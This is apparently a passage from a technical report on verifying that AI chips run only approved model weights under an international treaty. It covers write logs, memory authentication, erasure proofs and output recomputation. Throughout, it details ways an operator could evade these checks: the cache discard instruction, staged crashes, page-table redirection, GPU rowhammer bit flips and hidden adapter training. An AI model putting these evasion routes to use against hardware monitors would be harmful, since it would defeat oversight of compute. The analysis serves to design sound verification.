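In KI-Mon's prototype, a 50 MHz processor shared a single bus with its memory. Only one component could use the bus in any clock cycle, so one tap was enough to detect every write. An H100 moves about 3 TB per second and spreads consecutive addresses over many cache slices and several memory stacks that work in parallel, so no single bus carries all the writes.

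A log, like a lock, only has to compare each address with the region's two ends, so the size of the memory matters less than the number of places to watch. One approach is to extend RATA's formula with a term for each component that can write to HBM, but the log would then miss writes from any component left out. Watching a point that all writes have to pass through is safer.

| Position of the monitor | What it would detect | Main weakness |
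|---|---|---|
| Page tables | Writes that use the watched entries | Misses writes by other routes |
| Entrance to each slice of the L2 cache | Every write request that goes through the cache | Requires changes deep inside the GPU |
| Memory controllers | Data that leaves the cache for HBM | Late or missing records |
| Base of each memory stack | Data that arrives in that stack | Late or missing records, and only part of the region |

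The L2 cache, which holds 50 MB on an H100, lies between the cores and HBM, so programs can use a changed weight before it reaches HBM. *Neverland* (2019), a proposal for protecting operating systems, points out that monitors on the memory side of a cache need regular cache flushes to detect every change. Moon also lists attacks that stay inside the cache as a limitation of bus monitoring. Vigilare's prototype avoided part of the problem because its processor had a write-through cache, which sends every write to memory immediately. NVIDIA's L2 doesn't write changed data to memory until it needs the space.

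During inference, changed data normally moves from the cache to HBM very quickly. At 3 TB per second, the chip reads 50 MB of new data in about 17 microseconds, which pushes most older data out of the cache. A monitor at the memory controllers would therefore detect ordinary training, which changes far more data than the cache can hold. It would be less reliable for small edits, because several changes to the same weight can reach HBM as a single write, with only the time of the last step. NVIDIA's low-level instruction set also has a discard instruction that drops cached data without writing it back, so a kernel might be able to alter a few weights, use them, and leave nothing for the monitor to record.

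The entrance to the L2 cache looks like the best place to detect writes to the weight region. The smaller caches inside the multiprocessors pass their writes on to L2, and other components' accesses to HBM are generally thought to go through it too, although only NVIDIA could confirm this for every control processor. Each L2 slice would need a pair of comparators, and the record would change if any slice detected a write. Atomic operations would have to count as writes, because L2 performs them itself. The extra circuitry would be tiny compared with the rest of the chip, but it can't be added to existing chips.

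A monitor outside the GPU would be no substitute, because the connections to HBM run inside the package and leave no bus for an outside device to tap. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* mentions a design called MGuard that puts the monitor inside a memory module. Here, the equivalent would be to put it in the logic chip at the bottom of each HBM stack. The verifier could then rely on a memory manufacturer instead of NVIDIA, but the monitor would miss any writes still held in the GPU's cache.

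Even a monitor in the right place receives only physical addresses, so the redirection attacks on page tables also work against a log. *RiskiM*, another monitor for operating systems, deals with this problem through an interface that gives it the processor's internal state.

### How much to record

RATA keeps one record for the whole attested memory. A more detailed log could keep one bit for each page. An 80 GiB memory has

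80 GiB / 2 MiB = 40,960 pages

so the bits take up 5 KiB. (A GiB is about 7 percent more than a GB, which is why this number is higher than the 38,000 pages given earlier for 80 GB.) Since the chip spreads each page over many cache slices, each slice would need its own copy of the bits, or about 500 KiB in total if there are 100 slices.

The bits would help a verifier distinguish a training step, which changes nearly all of the roughly 30,500 pages that a 64 GB model occupies, from a stray write by faulty software, which affects one or two. The verifier would also know which pages to hash again. But single bits have the weakness described above if each report clears them. Storing an eight-byte timestamp for each page avoids this and takes 320 KiB, not counting any copies for the slices.

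The most detailed log has an entry for every write. GPUs typically access memory in units of 32 bytes, and an entry with an eight-byte address and an eight-byte time takes up 16 bytes. At full speed, this would produce

(3 × 10¹² / 32) × 16 = 1.5 × 10¹² bytes per second

or 1.5 TB per second, half of the memory's own bandwidth. A PCIe 5.0 link could carry only about 4 percent of it.

| Log | Size for 80 GiB | What the verifier learns |
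|---|---|---|
| One time or one challenge | 8 or 32 bytes | Whether there was a write, and with a clock, when the last one was |
| One bit per page | 5 KiB | Which pages changed |
| One time per page | 320 KiB | When each page last changed |
| One entry per write | Up to 1.5 TB per second | The time and place of each write |

In honest operation, a log of every write would be empty most of the time. Loading 64 GB of weights would add two billion entries, which would take up 32 GB, and a single training step would add as many. Nearly all of these entries are useless to a verifier, because the first unexplained write is already a reason to investigate. Hardware could merge neighbouring writes into one entry with a start address, a length and a time, and set a flag if its buffer overflows.

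### Tracking changed pages on today's GPUs

CPUs record which memory pages have changed by using a dirty bit in the page table, which the hardware sets when a program writes to the page. Cloud companies use this bit to move a running virtual machine to another server, by copying its memory while it runs and then recopying only the pages that changed. A write log could build on the same bit, but GPUs seem to lack it. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) state in *PARALLELGPUOS* that GPU hardware has no dirty bit.

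Huang and colleagues track writes in software. Their system intercepts every request to start a kernel and uses the request's arguments to work out which memory buffers the kernel will write to. NVIDIA's documentation gives this information for the company's own kernels, which make up as much as 95 percent of some workloads. For other kernels, the system guesses, and while it makes a copy of memory, it runs versions of those kernels with extra instructions that check the guess. The guesses were right in all the applications they tested. On an A100, the method cut the interruption caused by moving a running Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights from 7.9 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

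This works well for a cloud company that trusts its own software, but an operator that wanted to cheat could start a kernel without going through the interception. *CRIUgpu* (2025) describes several older tools that also depend on interception. They replace the functions of NVIDIA's library with versions that log each call. The user turns these tools on by setting a variable when the program starts, and can avoid the logging by not setting it.

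*Concordia* (Gan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that stays on the GPU while the model runs and compares the memory itself with an earlier copy, 4 KB at a time. On a Blackwell workstation GPU, it checked 256 MB in about half a millisecond. At the same speed, 64 GB would take about 0.13 seconds, but a model of that size and its copy would not both fit on an 80 GB chip. Like hashing, this method also misses any change that is reversed before the next check.

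Gan and colleagues built Concordia to recover conversations after a crash, so it tracks working data and adapters. Users register the model's base weights as unchangeable, and Concordia does not check whether they change. This is reasonable for recovery, but those weights are the memory a treaty verifier cares about.

Firmware might provide a partial log on existing chips by using page permissions. *CRUM* (2018), a system for saving the state of GPU programs, protects pages in the host's memory and records each access that causes a fault. Signed firmware that controls the GPU's page tables could similarly mark the weights as read-only, record the time when a write faults, and then make the page writable. If each fault took 20 microseconds, which is only a guess, the faults would add about 0.6 seconds to a full rewrite of a 64 GB model. But this log would miss writes that don't use those page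 tables, such as writes from network cards.

### Authorised writes

RATA records only the latest write, so a legitimate write can hide an earlier one. Suppose the noon report is clean, and the operator then trains the model at 12:10 and loads another approved model at 12:50, as the rules allow. By one o'clock, the 12:50 entry has replaced the 12:10 entry from the training, and it matches the declared load.

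De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon have the verifier set t₀ to the time of the last authorised change, so their guarantee was never meant to cover anything earlier. On a busy server, the chip would have to sign a report immediately before each authorised write. Alternatively, it could keep a running hash of its history:

c_new = H(c_old || t_first || t_last || root)

For each episode of writing, t_first and t_last are the times of the first and last write, and root is the hash of the weights afterwards. The chip has to protect only the current value of c. The full list can be kept in ordinary storage, because if someone deleted or edited an entry, the value computed from the list would no longer match c. At 64 bytes per entry, a chip that receives new experts every ten minutes, as in DeepSeek's example, would add about 9 KB a day to the list.

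The length of each episode also matters. Loading and hashing 64 GB takes at least 1.7 seconds. If the rules allow ten seconds to leave a margin, an operator with 144 authorised writes a day could run unapproved weights for up to 24 minutes a day. The verifier can set a tighter limit, or the firmware can refuse to run the operator's kernels until the new hash matches, as with the lock.

When many chips work together, the verifier may want to know that they all held approved weights at the same time, because an operator could otherwise move a secret job from chip to chip ahead of the checks. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show how to find a period when all the chips were unchanged. It begins with the latest write on any chip and ends with the earliest request for a report. If eight chips finished loading between 9:00 and 9:40 and the verifier sent its requests from 13:00 onward, all eight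 were unchanged from 9:40 to 13:00. If chips receive authorised writes every few minutes at different times, there may be no common period, in which case the verifier has to follow each chip's history.

### False alarms, resets and lost records

Some writes will have innocent causes. A program might write a value that is already there, which RATA still counts as a modification. The driver may move pages to make room, or working data may share a page with the end of a tensor. Software can avoid most of this by giving the weights their own pages and leaving them in place. In the remaining cases, the firmware can rehash the weights. A match shows that the weights are correct now, but not that they were correct a moment earlier, so the verifier would still have to judge the write by its length and the number of pages affected.

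Both versions of RATA treat every reset as a write. This catches an attacker who reprograms the device through a cable, since that requires a restart. On AI chips, every crash would also need an explanation. If each chip restarted once a month, which is a guess, a site with 10,000 chips would report over 300 restarts a day. No inspector could investigate them all, but automatic rules could accept most restarts if an approved load follows within a minute or two.

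A more serious problem is that a power cut can erase the record, so a staged crash could hide an hour of training. Storing the record in memory that survives a power cut would solve this. Alternatively, the chip could send out a signed copy of the record every ten seconds, so a crash could hide at most ten seconds of training. At 64 bytes each, the copies would total about 550 KB a day. An hour of training would then show up either as a recorded write or as 360 missing copies.

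Concordia's recovery log handles a crash in the middle of a record by ending each entry with a marker that makes it valid. Recovery starts from the last entry with a marker. Gan and colleagues assume that components fail by stopping, not by producing false data, so a verifier would also need signatures.

### Logging compared with locking

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon chose detection because owners need to update their devices, often remotely, and read-only memory would prevent this. AI servers that switch between approved models have a similar need. Logging never blocks an honest program, and operators don't have to unlock anything before loading weights. A stray write to locked memory causes a fault and perhaps an interruption for users, while a logged one leads the verifier to ask about it, which could be worse if the two states already distrust each other.

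A log reveals training only after it has happened. By the time the verifier reads it, the operator may have copied the new weights to another site, and no penalty can undo that. A log can deter a state that fears being caught, but only a lock could stop a state that is about to leave the agreement anyway, and only while the lock holds.

Logging writes and blocking them take nearly the same hardware. Moon turned the Vigilare monitor into P-SnoopMon, which holds each write to memory for one clock cycle while it checks the address, and blocks the write if the address is protected. A log is easier to build into a fast chip because it can record a write slightly late, whereas a lock has to check the write before it takes effect.

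A manufacturer that added comparators at the entrance to the cache could use them for both write protection and logging. The chip would block writes to the weight region while the model runs and log each authorised opening of the region, with its duration and the hash computed afterwards. It should also log the writes it blocks, since repeated attempts would be a sign of faulty software or an operator testing the lock.

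## Checking weights each time they are read

Locks and logs act on write requests, but memory can also change without one, for example when a cell loses its charge or someone tampers with the memory stacks. Memory authentication therefore checks the data itself each time the chip reads it. Designers of secure processors developed the technique assuming that the chip is trustworthy and the memory outside it isn't. A treaty verifier also has the problem that the operator's software runs on the chip.

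### How a chip authenticates memory

The chip divides memory into blocks, often of 64 bytes, and stores a message authentication code (MAC) for each as a tag. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022), in *MGX*, describe the standard method. To write data U to physical address PA, the chip computes

V = U ⊕ AES_K1(PA || VN)

T = MAC_K2(V || PA || VN)

and stores V, the encrypted data, and T, the tag. K1 and K2 are secret keys inside the chip, AES is a standard cipher, and ⊕ (XOR) combines two strings bit by bit. VN is the block's version number, which goes up by one with every write.

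Suppose a block holds 32 weights and has version number 3. To read it, the chip does the following:

1. It fetches V and T from memory.
2. It looks up the version number, 3. There are too many version numbers to keep on the chip, so most of them are in memory as well.
3. It computes the tag again from V, PA and the number 3, and compares the result with T.
4. If the tags match, it decrypts V and passes the weights on. If they differ, it rejects the block.

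An attacker who changes V from outside has to guess the new tag, with a one in 18 billion billion chance of success for a 64-bit tag. Copying another block and its tag to this address also fails, because that tag includes a different address.

Replay is harder to prevent. The attacker saves V, T and the version number 3, waits until the chip has written version 4, and then puts all three back. The saved values match each other, so the comparison in step 3 would accept the old block. The chip therefore builds a tree over the version numbers, much like the Merkle tree over blocks of weights, and keeps the root on the chip. The restored version number 3 fails the check against this tree. The check takes an extra read for each level of the tree, until the chip reaches a node it has already checked and still has cached.

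The extra data also takes up a lot of space. Intel's SGX uses a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes, which adds 11 percent. For 64 GB of weights, the version numbers would take 7 GB and 64-bit tags another 8 GB. On an 80 GB H100, this would leave about 1 GB for the working data of all conversations combined, before counting the tree.

### One version number for the whole model

Inference never rewrites the weights, so all blocks of a loaded model can share one version number. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same group, uses this to remove version numbers from memory. The chip keeps the weights' version number in a register, CTR_W, and raises it by one when it loads another model. Step 2 of the read then needs no memory access. The design also needs no tree, because an attacker outside the chip can't change the register. A block left over from the previous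 model fails the check because its tag includes the old number.

Working data does change, but in a regular pattern on the chips studied. A second register counts the inputs, and this count followed by the layer number gives a new version number for each write. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the count, the chip can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key. A treaty verifier might not need version numbers for working data, since only the weights have to stay fixed.

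Inference reads weights in long runs, so it can also use fewer tags, each covering 1 KB instead of 64 bytes. The tags for 64 GB then take up 0.5 GB, and reading them adds about 0.8 percent to memory traffic.

All of this works only if nothing writes to the weights. If a kernel overwrote a block while CTR_W stayed the same, the old and new contents would both have valid tags, and an attacker could swap one for the other. The encryption would also leak information, because XORing the two encrypted versions gives the XOR of the two originals. The chip therefore has to block writes to the region or count them, which again requires a lock or a log.

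*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that increments a counter, CTR_W, whenever the weights change, including during training. If the chip included this counter in its signed reports, equal values in two reports would show that no update had occurred between them, much like the session number of a firmware lock.

On a GPU, programs can write anywhere in any order, so the hardware has no advance information about which data will stay fixed. *Common Counters*, by Na, Lee and colleagues, describes a GPU that keeps a counter for each block of memory. As a shortcut, after each kernel or data transfer, the GPU identifies stretches of memory in which every block has the same count, and it keeps these few shared counts on the chip. Much of the memory in the programs they studied was written only once, when the host copied in the data, as are weights used for inference.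 Other researchers have proposed GPUs that detect read-only regions and give each a shared counter.

### What the designs cost in tests

Without such shortcuts, memory authentication can slow a GPU severely. Na and colleagues simulated an existing scheme and found that memory-intensive programs lost between 45 and 78 percent of their speed. The largest loss was in a benchmark that multiplies matrices by vectors, the operation that makes up most of the work in generating text. *PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) reduces the overhead by reorganizing how the GPU stores and caches tags and counters, but the overhead stays much higher than in designs that exploit fixed data.

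| Design | Test | Slowdown with earlier protection | Slowdown with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| MgX, by Hua and colleagues | Simulated accelerator, four image classifiers | 15% for inference, 24% for training | Under 1% |
| GuardNN, by Hua and colleagues | Simulation based on Google's first AI chip; image, language, speech and recommendation models | 25% for inference, 29% for training | 5% for inference, 7% for training |
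| MGX, by Hua and colleagues | Simulated accelerator, several kinds of neural network | 28% on average | 3.2% for inference, 4.7% for training |
| Common Counters, by Na and colleagues | Simulated GPU, general benchmarks | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| PSSM, by Yuan and colleagues | Average for secure GPU memory | 59% | 17% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different chips, programs and baselines. The 2.9 percent for Common Counters also relies on a separate technique for reducing tag traffic. GuardNN reports overheads of "1.05%" and "1.07%", but these probably mean 1.05 and 1.07 times the unprotected running time, since the same paper puts the overhead for one of the models at 5 percent.

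GuardNN also has a prototype on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, where the slowdown was at most 3.1 percent. But the prototype only encrypts memory and doesn't check tags, so GuardNN's integrity figures come from simulation. The simulated models are small by current standards, and GuardNN's simulation used ordinary DDR4 memory. No one seems to have tested this kind of protection on a chip with HBM running a model with tens of billions of weights.

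### An estimate for the H100

Petrie and Aarne estimate the work needed to protect all of an H100's HBM traffic with AES-GCM, a common method that encrypts data and computes a tag. With a 256-bit key, AES takes 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they put at roughly 50 operations per byte. The tag adds half as much again, for a total of 75. The chip moves about 3,000 GB per second to and from HBM and can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, so the share is

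(3000 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11 percent

The same calculation gives about 3 percent for NVLink traffic and 0.5 percent for PCIe. A verifier who only wants to detect changes doesn't need the encryption, and tags alone take about 25 operations per byte, or 4 percent.

Petrie and Aarne offer the 11 percent as an order of magnitude. It doesn't measure how much of the chip's capacity a software update would use, because nearly all of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations come from the matrix units, which can't run AES. The H100's ordinary integer units can execute about 14 trillion instructions per second (132 multiprocessors with 64 units each, at 1.7 GHz), but the job requires 225 trillion operations per second. Even if each instruction processed four bytes at once, these units would be about four times too slow.

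Dedicated circuits would make full protection practical. The AES part of the calculation doesn't depend on the data, so an engine can do it in advance and add almost no delay. Hua and colleagues base their estimate for GuardNN on a published AES engine that processes about 1 gigabit per second. Made in a 28-nanometre process, it takes up 0.0031 mm² and uses 3.85 milliwatts. Google's first AI chip would need 344 of these engines, adding 0.3 percent to its area and 1.8 percent to its power.

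An H100 has far more memory bandwidth and would need about 24,000 engines. Built in the same older process, they would take up 75 mm² and use 93 watts, or about 9 percent of the H100's area and 13 percent of its power. The H100's transistors are much smaller, so the actual overhead is probably a few percent at most. But the engines have to sit between the cache and HBM, so adding them would require a new chip.

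Checking only some reads would take even less computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for network traffic. The sender attaches real tags to a secret random selection of blocks and dummy tags to the rest, and the receiver checks only some of the real tags. Random checks should work even better for weights, because the chip reads the same blocks repeatedly. At 3 TB per second, it can read 64 GB of weights about 47 times a second. If it checks 1 percent of reads at random, an altered block has a 62 percent chance of going undetected for a second, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going undetected for a minute. The cryptographic work falls from 11 percent of the chip's operations to about 0.1 percent.

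### Encryption of HBM on current chips

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the copy engines apply encryption at the edge of the protected memory region. According to Gu and colleagues, they may also copy data unencrypted within the region. This suggests that the H100 keeps plaintext in HBM but doesn't prove it, because the memory controllers could encrypt data without involving the copy engines.

A plausible reason to leave HBM unencrypted is that wires inside the chip's package are hard to probe. Graviton, an earlier design for secure GPUs, relies on this argument. Na and colleagues point out that the argument depends on stacked memory being safe from any physical attack, and that many GPUs use other kinds of memory.

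The accounts of confidential mode don't establish whether Blackwell or Rubin, the generation after it, encrypts or authenticates HBM. Blackwell's NVLink encryption protects data moving between GPUs, not data stored in HBM. A verifier would need NVIDIA's specification for each of the three generations before assuming that it encrypts or authenticates HBM.

The verifier would also have to ask separately about encryption and tags. With the XOR method above but no tags, flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, and the chip doesn't detect the change.

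### Bit flips

DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM and graphics cards, stores each bit as a small electric charge, which can leak or change at random. An attacker can also cause such errors through rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation cards. The resulting bit flips reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80 percent.

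*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later attacks took control of the whole system by flipping bits in the GPU's page tables. The paper's own attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs with error correction switched off, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that the chip uses to detect and repair errors. Lin and colleagues assume that these cards use one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. Such a code can repair one flipped bit, and can detect two but not repair them. Three or more flips can look like a single flip in a different position, so the chip may change the wrong bit and pass on bad data without reporting an error.

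NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against rowhammer, and ECC stopped the earlier attacks. With ECC on, the new attack still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an RTX A6000, and each error made the GPU unusable until a reset. The researchers also observed silent corruption with ECC on. All four cards use GDDR6, so these results don't show how vulnerable HBM is.

Page permissions don't prevent bit flips, because the attacking program only accesses memory that it's allowed to use. Locks and write logs also fail, because no write request contains the address of the damaged cell. Rehashing the weights would detect a flip if it's still there at the next check. A keyed tag would detect it at the next read, before the chip computes with the wrong value, and would almost certainly catch the triple flips that ECC misses. If the chip applies ECC before checking the tag, harmless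 single flips cause no alarm.

Bit flips are a poor way to train a model in secret, because training has to change millions of weights to particular values. The bigger risk is that an attacker could flip a few bits in the page tables to remove a read-only permission or point a program to other memory, even if the driver no longer controls those tables.

After an uncorrectable memory error, the GPU replaces the damaged row with a spare at the next reset, and even an honest operator has to reload the weights. The rules would need to accept this as an authorised write. A dishonest operator might blame a failed check on faulty memory, but the excuse would be easy to test, because a memory error damages a few blocks while a training step changes nearly all of them.

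### Who holds the key

Ordinary memory authentication does not stop the operator from training. When a training kernel writes a new weight, the chip automatically computes a valid tag for it on the way to HBM, so the operator doesn't need to know the key. The tag shows that the data came from this chip, which is also true of weights written by a training kernel running on it.

A valid tag could show that a block holds approved weights if the chip used a separate key for the weight region and only signed loading firmware could create tags with it. The firmware would load the weights, compare their hash with the approved value, and create the tags only if the two matched. Unlike a write lock, this would let a kernel overwrite a weight, but the block would then have no valid tag, so the next read would fail and the chip would not use the altered weight.

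| Who can create tags for the weight region | What a valid tag shows |
|---|---|
| The operator's software | Nothing |
| The chip, automatically for every write | Nobody changed the block from outside the chip |
| Loading firmware, after checking the approved hash | The block belongs to the approved model and is at the right address |

The firmware would also have to generate a new key or raise the version number each time it loads a model. Otherwise the operator could save blocks of an earlier approved model, along with their tags, and mix them into the current one.

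In GuardNN, a remote user and the chip agree on a session key, and the chip decrypts incoming weights with that key. The host processor schedules the work but doesn't have the key, so it can't load other weights into the session. This protects the user from the server's owner, but an operator that is both user and owner could start a session and load any weights.

A verifier could still use GuardNN's signatures. The chip hashes the weights and inputs as they arrive and keeps a hash of the instructions it executes. On request, it signs these together with a hash of the output. The verifier can then check that an output came from the approved weights, which a tag alone can't show. Signing took 4.8 milliseconds on the prototype's small control processor. But because the host must request each signature, an operator could run an undeclared job without producing one.

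## Other copies, adapters and the weights actually used

Hashes, locks, write logs and memory tags all cover one region of memory. An operator can leave that region alone and run other weights from elsewhere in HBM, and these mechanisms would still correctly show that the approved weights are unchanged. The verifier can respond by accounting for the rest of the memory or checking the outputs.

### Code on a microcontroller and weights on a GPU

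RATA, the write log for microcontrollers, avoids the problem because its attested range covers all of program memory, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon assume that the processor executes instructions only from there. Malware can be stored in data memory, but it can't run until it is copied into program memory, and the circuit records that write. If the record shows no write since noon, no other program has run since then.

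A GPU has no such rule for weights, because weights are data. A kernel receives the addresses of its inputs when it starts, and it can read any address that its page table maps, including addresses in main memory or on a neighbouring GPU. It can multiply by those numbers without first copying them into the weight region. (RATA doesn't watch data memory on its own devices either. If a microcontroller kept the weights of a small neural network there, the operator could change them without leaving a record.)

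A chip designer could add a rule that the matrix units accept a multiplication only if one of the two tables comes from the weight region. This would stop ordinary inference, because attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, multiplies two tables of working data. If the rule exempted attention, an operator could present any multiplication as attention. Restricting the chip to approved kernels would work better, but the verifier would have to review every update to the inference software.

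### How much training fits beside the model

Serving a model at 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes per weight. Training takes far more. With Adam, a standard training method for language models, the usual recipe needs

2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes

per weight: the weight itself, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that set the size of each step. Intermediate results need further space.

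On an 80 GB H100 with a locked model of 32 billion weights, 16 GB remains for everything else.

| Training job | Weights, gradients and Adam's data | Fits in 16 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 billion weights of the approved model | 512 GB | No |
| A separate model with 1 billion weights | 16 GB | No, because intermediate results need space too |
| A separate model with 0.5 billion weights | 8 GB | Yes |
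| An adapter with 256 million weights | 4.1 GB | Yes |

These limits apply to one chip, but an operator can combine many. If 128 chips each set aside 4 GB, together they have the 512 GB needed to train a second copy of the approved model in full. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips promising, and give 128 chips as an example group size. The link out of a group would have enough bandwidth for the tokens of ordinary inference but not for the gradients of a large training run. This would stop groups from training together, but the 128 chips within a group could still train a model together.

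The operator could also use the server's main memory. The precise copy and the two averages take 12 bytes per weight, or 384 GB for the approved model, and the main processor can update them there. Each training step would then send 64 GB of gradients out of the GPU and 64 GB of new weights back, which takes about a second each way over PCIe. The second copy of the weights wouldn't fit in the spare HBM, so the GPU would have to fetch it layer by layer. This would be slow, but a patient operator might accept it.

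A smaller approved model leaves more memory free. If the weight region holds 8 billion weights, 64 GB is left, which is enough to train a separate model with about 3 billion weights on the same chip.

### Training an adapter on locked weights

Adapters are the easiest training to hide, because they use the locked weights exactly as they are. Take a layer that computes y = Wx + B(Ax) from the locked table W and an unmerged adapter's tables A and B, and let g be the gradient of the error with respect to y. The training software then needs

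∇_B L = g (Ax)ᵀ

∇_A L = Bᵀ g xᵀ

∇_x L = Wᵀg + AᵀBᵀg

The first two gradients update the adapter, and the third passes the error back to the previous layer. The chip reads W in this last step but never writes to it, so a write lock doesn't slow the training.

Existing software can already serve a model to users and train adapters on the same GPUs. *FlexLLM* (2024) describes a system that does both with one set of base weights. It combines the two jobs because generating text uses mostly memory bandwidth, while training uses mostly arithmetic. In the paper's tests, the system outperformed a setup that ran the jobs separately on twice as many GPUs. *DeltaServe* (2026) presents another system for serving and fine-tuning together. Both systems have a commercial purpose, but an operator could use such software to train in secret on chips declared for inference.

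The adapter in the table above has 0.8 percent as many weights as the model. Training it also requires memory for intermediate results. For a model with 64 layers that each pass on 5,120 numbers per token, the software can store only those numbers and recompute the rest. This takes 655 KB per token, or 2.7 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens. With the 4.1 GB from the table, the secret job needs about 7 GB of memory.

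An operator could also freeze a finished adapter and train another on top of it. A frozen adapter takes up only 0.5 GB, so several could accumulate beside the locked model. But adapters specialise an existing model and could hardly replace training a new one from scratch. The negotiators would have to decide whether a treaty should count adapters as prohibited training.

### Accounting for the rest of HBM

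The verifier could ask the operator to declare what every part of HBM contains. Most of the space outside the weight region holds the keys and values that a language model stores for each token of a conversation. For a 32-billion-weight model with 64 layers and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, each 128 numbers long, one token takes up

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes

The 16 GB beside the weights can therefore hold about 61,000 tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, for an average of about 5,400 tokens per prompt and 600 per answer. At about 6,000 tokens per conversation, 16 GB holds ten conversations at once. A secret adapter job that took up 7 GB would leave room for five.

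If the operator's records show how many conversations the chip handled at each moment and how long they were, the verifier can work out how much memory those conversations needed and ask about the rest. The operator might falsely claim that training data is part of a conversation. To test this, the verifier could recompute a random sample of the declared keys and values from the text. The same paper found that recomputed keys match to the last bit when the hardware, software and settings are the same, so an honest operator should pass. As with rehashing, the verifier needs a way to read the memory that doesn't depend on the operator's driver.

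A limit on unexplained space would have to be tight to prevent adapter training. Training an adapter a quarter as large on texts of 512 tokens takes only about 1.4 GB. But legitimate inference software also reserves space for conversations that haven't started, and user demand changes from second to second. With a limit of 1 GB, the software could keep free space for only about 3,800 tokens, less than one average request. It would have to fill the rest of the free space with data the verifier could check.

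### Proofs of erasure

Random data is the obvious choice for filling memory. In a proof of secure erasure, the operator overwrites memory with data chosen by the verifier, which leaves no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) gives a definition that goes back to Perito and Tsudik. Under this definition, the device must at some point hold the same string as the verifier, and the string must be as large as the device's entire writable memory. In the simplest version, the verifier sends a random string of that size and asks for it back.

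The operator could cheat by keeping the string on another machine, so most earlier designs assume that the device has no outside contact during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues prove three protocols secure under the weaker assumption that communication with an outside helper is relatively slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes one older protocol that erases all of memory but needs more computation than any of the others, and another that needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of memory.

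The engineering firm Amodo Design has adapted the method of Bursuc and colleagues to AI servers, as described by samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends a short seed, and the device computes a label for each location in memory:

L(n) = H(n || L(p₁) || … || L(p_k))

Here H is a hash function and p₁ to p_k are earlier locations in a graph that both sides know. The verifier then asks for the labels at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. A dishonest device might discard some labels and recompute them when asked. The processor in Amodo's tests could compute 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so the graph ensures that recomputing any stored label takes at least 65,536 hashes.

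This protection requires many extra hashes, because most labels serve only as intermediate steps. With one large graph, filling 130 GiB would have taken 61 hours. Amodo divided the memory into chunks with smaller graphs, and now estimates that filling all the memory in one compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. The disks could take more than a day, because the tray has 15 TB of storage and Amodo's test drive averaged only 160 MiB per second over a full terabyte, despite an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second.

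A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 percent of an operator's serving time. It would also erase the conversations in memory, but this matters less because an H100 could rebuild all 61,000 tokens in perhaps ten seconds. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the rebuild takes 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations.

Wipes could be much faster if the weights stayed in locked regions and the verifier sent the random data over the network. Amodo considers links of 400 gigabits per second. At that speed, filling the free HBM of eight GPUs and 2 TB of main memory would take less than a minute, provided that each server had its own link. Without a lock, the verifier could count the weights as part of the filling and request random blocks of them too. But trained weights have patterns that random data lacks, so the operator might be able to compress them. If it could losslessly compress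 64 GB of weights by 20 percent, it would gain about 13 GB of hidden space.

All connected machines have to be full at the same time, or the operator can move its secret data from one to the next. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a read from a server's own main memory and one to two microseconds for a read from another server's. A millisecond deadline is far too loose to tell the two apart. The verifier would need a probe very close to the server, or would have to disconnect the cables. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can make this distinction.

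A wipe also has a TOCTOU gap, because the operator can start training again as soon as the wipe ends. But it destroys any progress stored on the machines. If the verifier wiped a sealed group of servers every week, including their disks, no secret training run inside the group could last longer than a week. Adapters may again be an exception, because drivers and the operating system occupy some memory that a wipe can't reach. Amodo expects this memory to total less than 1 GiB, so a finished adapter of 0.5 GB might fit there, depending on the exact amount.

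### Recomputing a sample of outputs

The second approach checks what the chip computed, wherever it read the weights from. The operator records its work, the verifier picks some of the records, and a trusted computer repeats those calculations with the approved weights. If the operator used other weights, whether by remapping addresses or by adding an undeclared adapter, the results would normally differ.

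The operator must not be able to change its records after learning which ones the verifier has picked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that hash all network traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. When the verifier picks a hash, the operator has to supply the prompts and answers behind it, and a secure facility reproduces the exact network packets. In Cankaya's version, the facility is inside the operator's own data centre and releases little more than a verdict, which keeps the weights and users' conversations secret.

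Cankaya also developed bit-exact recomputation, which needs no tolerance. It requires the operator to record the GPU model, the exact weights and their number format, how the model is divided among GPUs, how many requests are processed together in each pass, and the software versions, including any custom kernels. The number of requests affects the result because GPU software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the order affects rounding.

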